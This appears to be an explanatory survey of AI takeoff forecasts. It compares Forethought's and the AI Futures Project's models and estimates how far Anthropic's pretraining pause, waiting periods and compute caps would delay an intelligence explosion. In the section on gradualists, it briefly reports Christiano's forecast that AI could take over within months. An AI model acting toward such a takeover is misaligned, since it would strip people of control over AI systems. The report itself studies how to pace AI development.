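Forethought sampled many combinations of values from its ranges. It estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. It also estimates about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months. For comparison, developers took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

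This model keeps the stock of chips fixed, but a tighter limit on experiments can still change the result. Forethought's simple formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so 900 times as much labour speeds up software progress about 15-fold. If labour's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the speed-up would be about fivefold, and the return to research would fall from 1.2 to 0.72, so progress would slow from the start. A limit on how far labour can replace compute, which the formula doesn't include, could reduce the speed-up further.

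Forethought's estimated return of 1.2 already allows for fixed compute. Like Eth and Davidson, Forethought first raises the estimate for image recognition, in this case to about 4. It then subtracts 1 because the supply of experiments stops growing, and cuts the result to 1.7 because some ideas become available only on larger hardware. The final cut, to 1.2, assumes that researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements by 2030. Compute limits therefore lower the return from about 4 to 1.7, and the table shows how much a change of that size can matter.

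AI researchers' guesses suggest that experiments matter less than Greenblatt's formula implies. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, a month-by-month forecast by the AI Futures Project, researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would make their progress 40% slower, which corresponds to an exponent on compute of about 0.22. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, the same cut would slow algorithmic progress by about 65%. But researchers know far more about managing with somewhat fewer chips than about sharing them with hundreds of times as many colleagues. In another survey, which Forethought also used, five researchers estimated how much Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

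Retraining models from scratch hardly changes the headline probabilities. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 20% to about 30% in a version where AI's help grows gradually over five years while compute also grows. Forethought thinks the chance is higher because it used a higher return and a greater distance to the limits in that version.

The distance to the limits of software efficiency is probably the least well-supported number in the model. Forethought estimates that the first AI able to do all AI research will need 100 to a million times as much training compute as a human brain uses while learning over a lifetime. It guesses that the best possible software could be 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than the brain, because it would have better learning material and fewer physical constraints. No measured improvement in AI training comes close to these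 totals. A shorter distance would have little effect on the chance of three years' progress in one year, but it could rule out ten years' progress in one year.

### A model that relies on research taste

The AI Futures Project's model assumes that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, regardless of AI progress. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, considers this assumption reasonable for about two years, unless the market crashes.

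In this model, AI first takes over coding, then the choice of experiments, and finally the rest of AI research. The project has to estimate how much effective compute each stage needs. It originally based the coding estimate on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

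Once AI writes all the code, extra labour adds little, because experiment compute limits the pace. Progress then accelerates mainly through "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If a laboratory's AI picks experiments that are twice as informative, the laboratory learns twice as much from the same chips. The model can therefore produce a fast takeoff even though experiments are a severe bottleneck.

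The project's forecasts moved sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The methods behind the earlier milestone give a range of dates:

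| Method | AI that replaces human researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

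The last row shows how much the result depends on METR's assessment, which the project converts to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecaster had a version of the model that gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match therefore relies on a small and unusual subset of the model's runs. When the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

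If Tadepalli is right that growth in experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up is closer to 1.4 than 1.7. That would be closer to what the old model predicted and would probably push the new dates back. All the methods except the staff survey would still give a fairly early date if recent trends continued, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

The need to test models outside the laboratory could slow takeoff as much as a shortage of chips. In ronbodkin's variant, AI gets better quickly at predicting which small experiments will work at larger scale, because laboratories can check the answers. It improves more slowly at judging whether a better score makes a model more useful in practice. Under these assumptions, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve equally fast, it arrives in June 2027,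 close to the AI Futures Project's forecast. Compute grows at the same rate in both cases, so the 20-month difference comes entirely from how fast AI learns to make judgements that are hard to check.

### Gradual forecasts

People who expect a slower takeoff usually think some input other than labour will limit research. Whitfill and colleagues make the most restrictive assumption, that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Adding AI researchers then has no effect, so the year in the worked example still brings only one year of progress. They acknowledge that others contest this assumption and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Their forecast therefore can't count as evidence against one.

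According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett allow for a burst of software progress but doubt that it would improve algorithms much more than tenfold. In the worked example, algorithms progressing at ten times the normal pace would reach a tenfold improvement in about two and a half months. If algorithmic progress then returned to normal while compute kept growing, the whole year would bring 1.9 years of progress. That would be a large acceleration, but Forethought gives about a 60% chance of progress at least 1.5 times as fast as that.

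Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the growth of compute. Suppose they cut that growth from 3.3-fold to 2.2-fold in the example year. With algorithms improving at their normal rate, the year would bring 0.8 years of progress instead of 1. With algorithms improving ten times as fast, it would bring 5.1 years of progress instead of 5.3. Longer lead times are a good reason to expect slower progress before AI takes over much of the research, but they would do little to slow a software intelligence explosion already under way.

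Some gradualists have changed their minds since METR's report. Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports that many sceptics remain. Christiano's new forecast doesn't necessarily contradict his old one. He had predicted that useful AI would speed up research before the most dramatic changes, and METR appears to have measured that speed-up.

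### Six weeks without pretraining

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters could now apply their models to a real decision to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

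The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Staff and AI agents keep running experiments, and the company can keep improving its existing models through post-training. It can also put the chips reserved for pretraining to other uses. When pretraining starts in January, the run can use six more weeks of discoveries.

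A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If final training runs use about a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, and progress is proportional to the compute in use, leaving the chips for those runs idle for 42 days would delay progress by about four days. Using the chips for experiments instead would shorten the delay.

This reasoning would fail if progress depended on new generations of AI models. In the apple-picking account, for example, delaying the next generation by six weeks would delay its burst of discoveries by up to six weeks. A model in which capability grows smoothly leaves out this effect, so two to three days is probably near the low end of the delay's effect on progress.

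Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

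Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and got similar results. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because they accumulate. Researchers build each AI model with help from a weaker one than they would otherwise have, so it arrives late, and then they have to wait again before using it. The total delay stays modest because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

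A waiting period matters more if AI speeds up research a lot. If each model helps only a little more than the last, researchers lose little by using the older one while they wait.

### Capping research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making AI more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would affect research every day because it would cover experiments, training and the AI agents that work on both. Companies could use their remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research.

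| Measure | Postpones AI that can do all AI research | Postpones later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 to 5 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion as a whole | |

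The growth equation helps explain why a cap on compute has a much larger effect. If AI does all the research and a laboratory has to cut all its research compute tenfold, it has a tenth of the AI labour and a tenth of the experiments. With λ = 0.6, this would slow algorithmic progress about fourfold. It also has a tenth of the training compute, so it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and these are harder to find.

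This second effect is moderate because the laboratory also has more time to train. If takeoff lasts 5.4 times as long at a tenth of the training rate, the laboratory accumulates about 54% of the training compute it otherwise would have, so its algorithms must be about 1.9 times as efficient at each stage. With β = 0.5, this makes further progress about 1.4 times slower, and multiplying the two effects gives the same slowdown of 5.4. Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model give a slowdown of about 6, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8.

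Larsen and Dean's example company now uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting this to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, which would cause a 2.9-fold slowdown by the same calculation. An intelligence explosion that was six months away would then be about 17 months away, a delay of just under a year.

Limiting experiments alone would have less effect, because training and AI labour could continue as before. In Greenblatt's formula, cutting experiment compute by a factor of 4.3 slows algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.9. But if labour and experiments are complements and labour is already abundant, progress slows almost in proportion to the cut in experiments, so the slowdown approaches a factor of 4.3. A cap on experiments would therefore be more effective under the same conditions that would make an intelligence explosion slow even without a cap.

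A constant cap adds most of its delay early in takeoff. Suppose that at full speed a takeoff would spend 12 months in its first stage, 4 in its second and 2 in its third. A cap that slows every stage threefold would add 24, 8 and 4 months, so two thirds of the extra time would come in the first stage, when AI is least capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) objects to constant caps for this reason, arguing that extra time is worth more later, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

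Unlike caps on R&D compute, rules that make labs use older models for research slow progress little at first and more later, because a model several months old falls further behind the newest ones as progress accelerates. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, so that the cap slows progress immediately and the delay keeps it slower. If they had to choose, they would slightly favour the cap, though they might change their minds.

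A percentage cap also weakens as companies install more chips. If a laboratory's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, 15% of its chips a year from now will be almost as many as the 64% it uses for research today. Larsen and Dean's cap would therefore set research compute back by about a year, but it would then keep growing at its old rate unless regulators lowered the percentage. If memory, factories or power slowed the growth in chips, the cap's effect would last longer. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the laboratory would need about 19 months to regain its present research compute.
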